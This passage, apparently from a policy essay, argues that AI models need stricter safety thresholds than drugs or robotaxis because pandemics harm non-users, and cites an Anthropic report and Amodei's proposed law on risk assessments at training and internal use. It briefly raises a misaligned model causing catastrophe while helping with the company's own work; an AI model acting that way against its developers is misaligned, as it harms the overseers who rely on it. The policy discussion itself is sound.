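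Most people who take a risky drug hope to benefit from it, but a pandemic started with an AI model's help would also kill people who had never used one. Pedestrians face the same unfairness from robotaxis, but a city can ban robotaxis, while no city or country can opt out of a pandemic. This is a reason to demand more safety than a model's paying customers would, and to give people outside the company's home country some say in the release threshold.

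Unlike an unreleased drug, an AI model can act inside the company that built it. In its August report, Anthropic treats a catastrophe from customers' use of a misaligned model as unlikely compared with one from use inside the company, where the models help with its own work. A threshold that applied only at release would come too late to address that danger. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.
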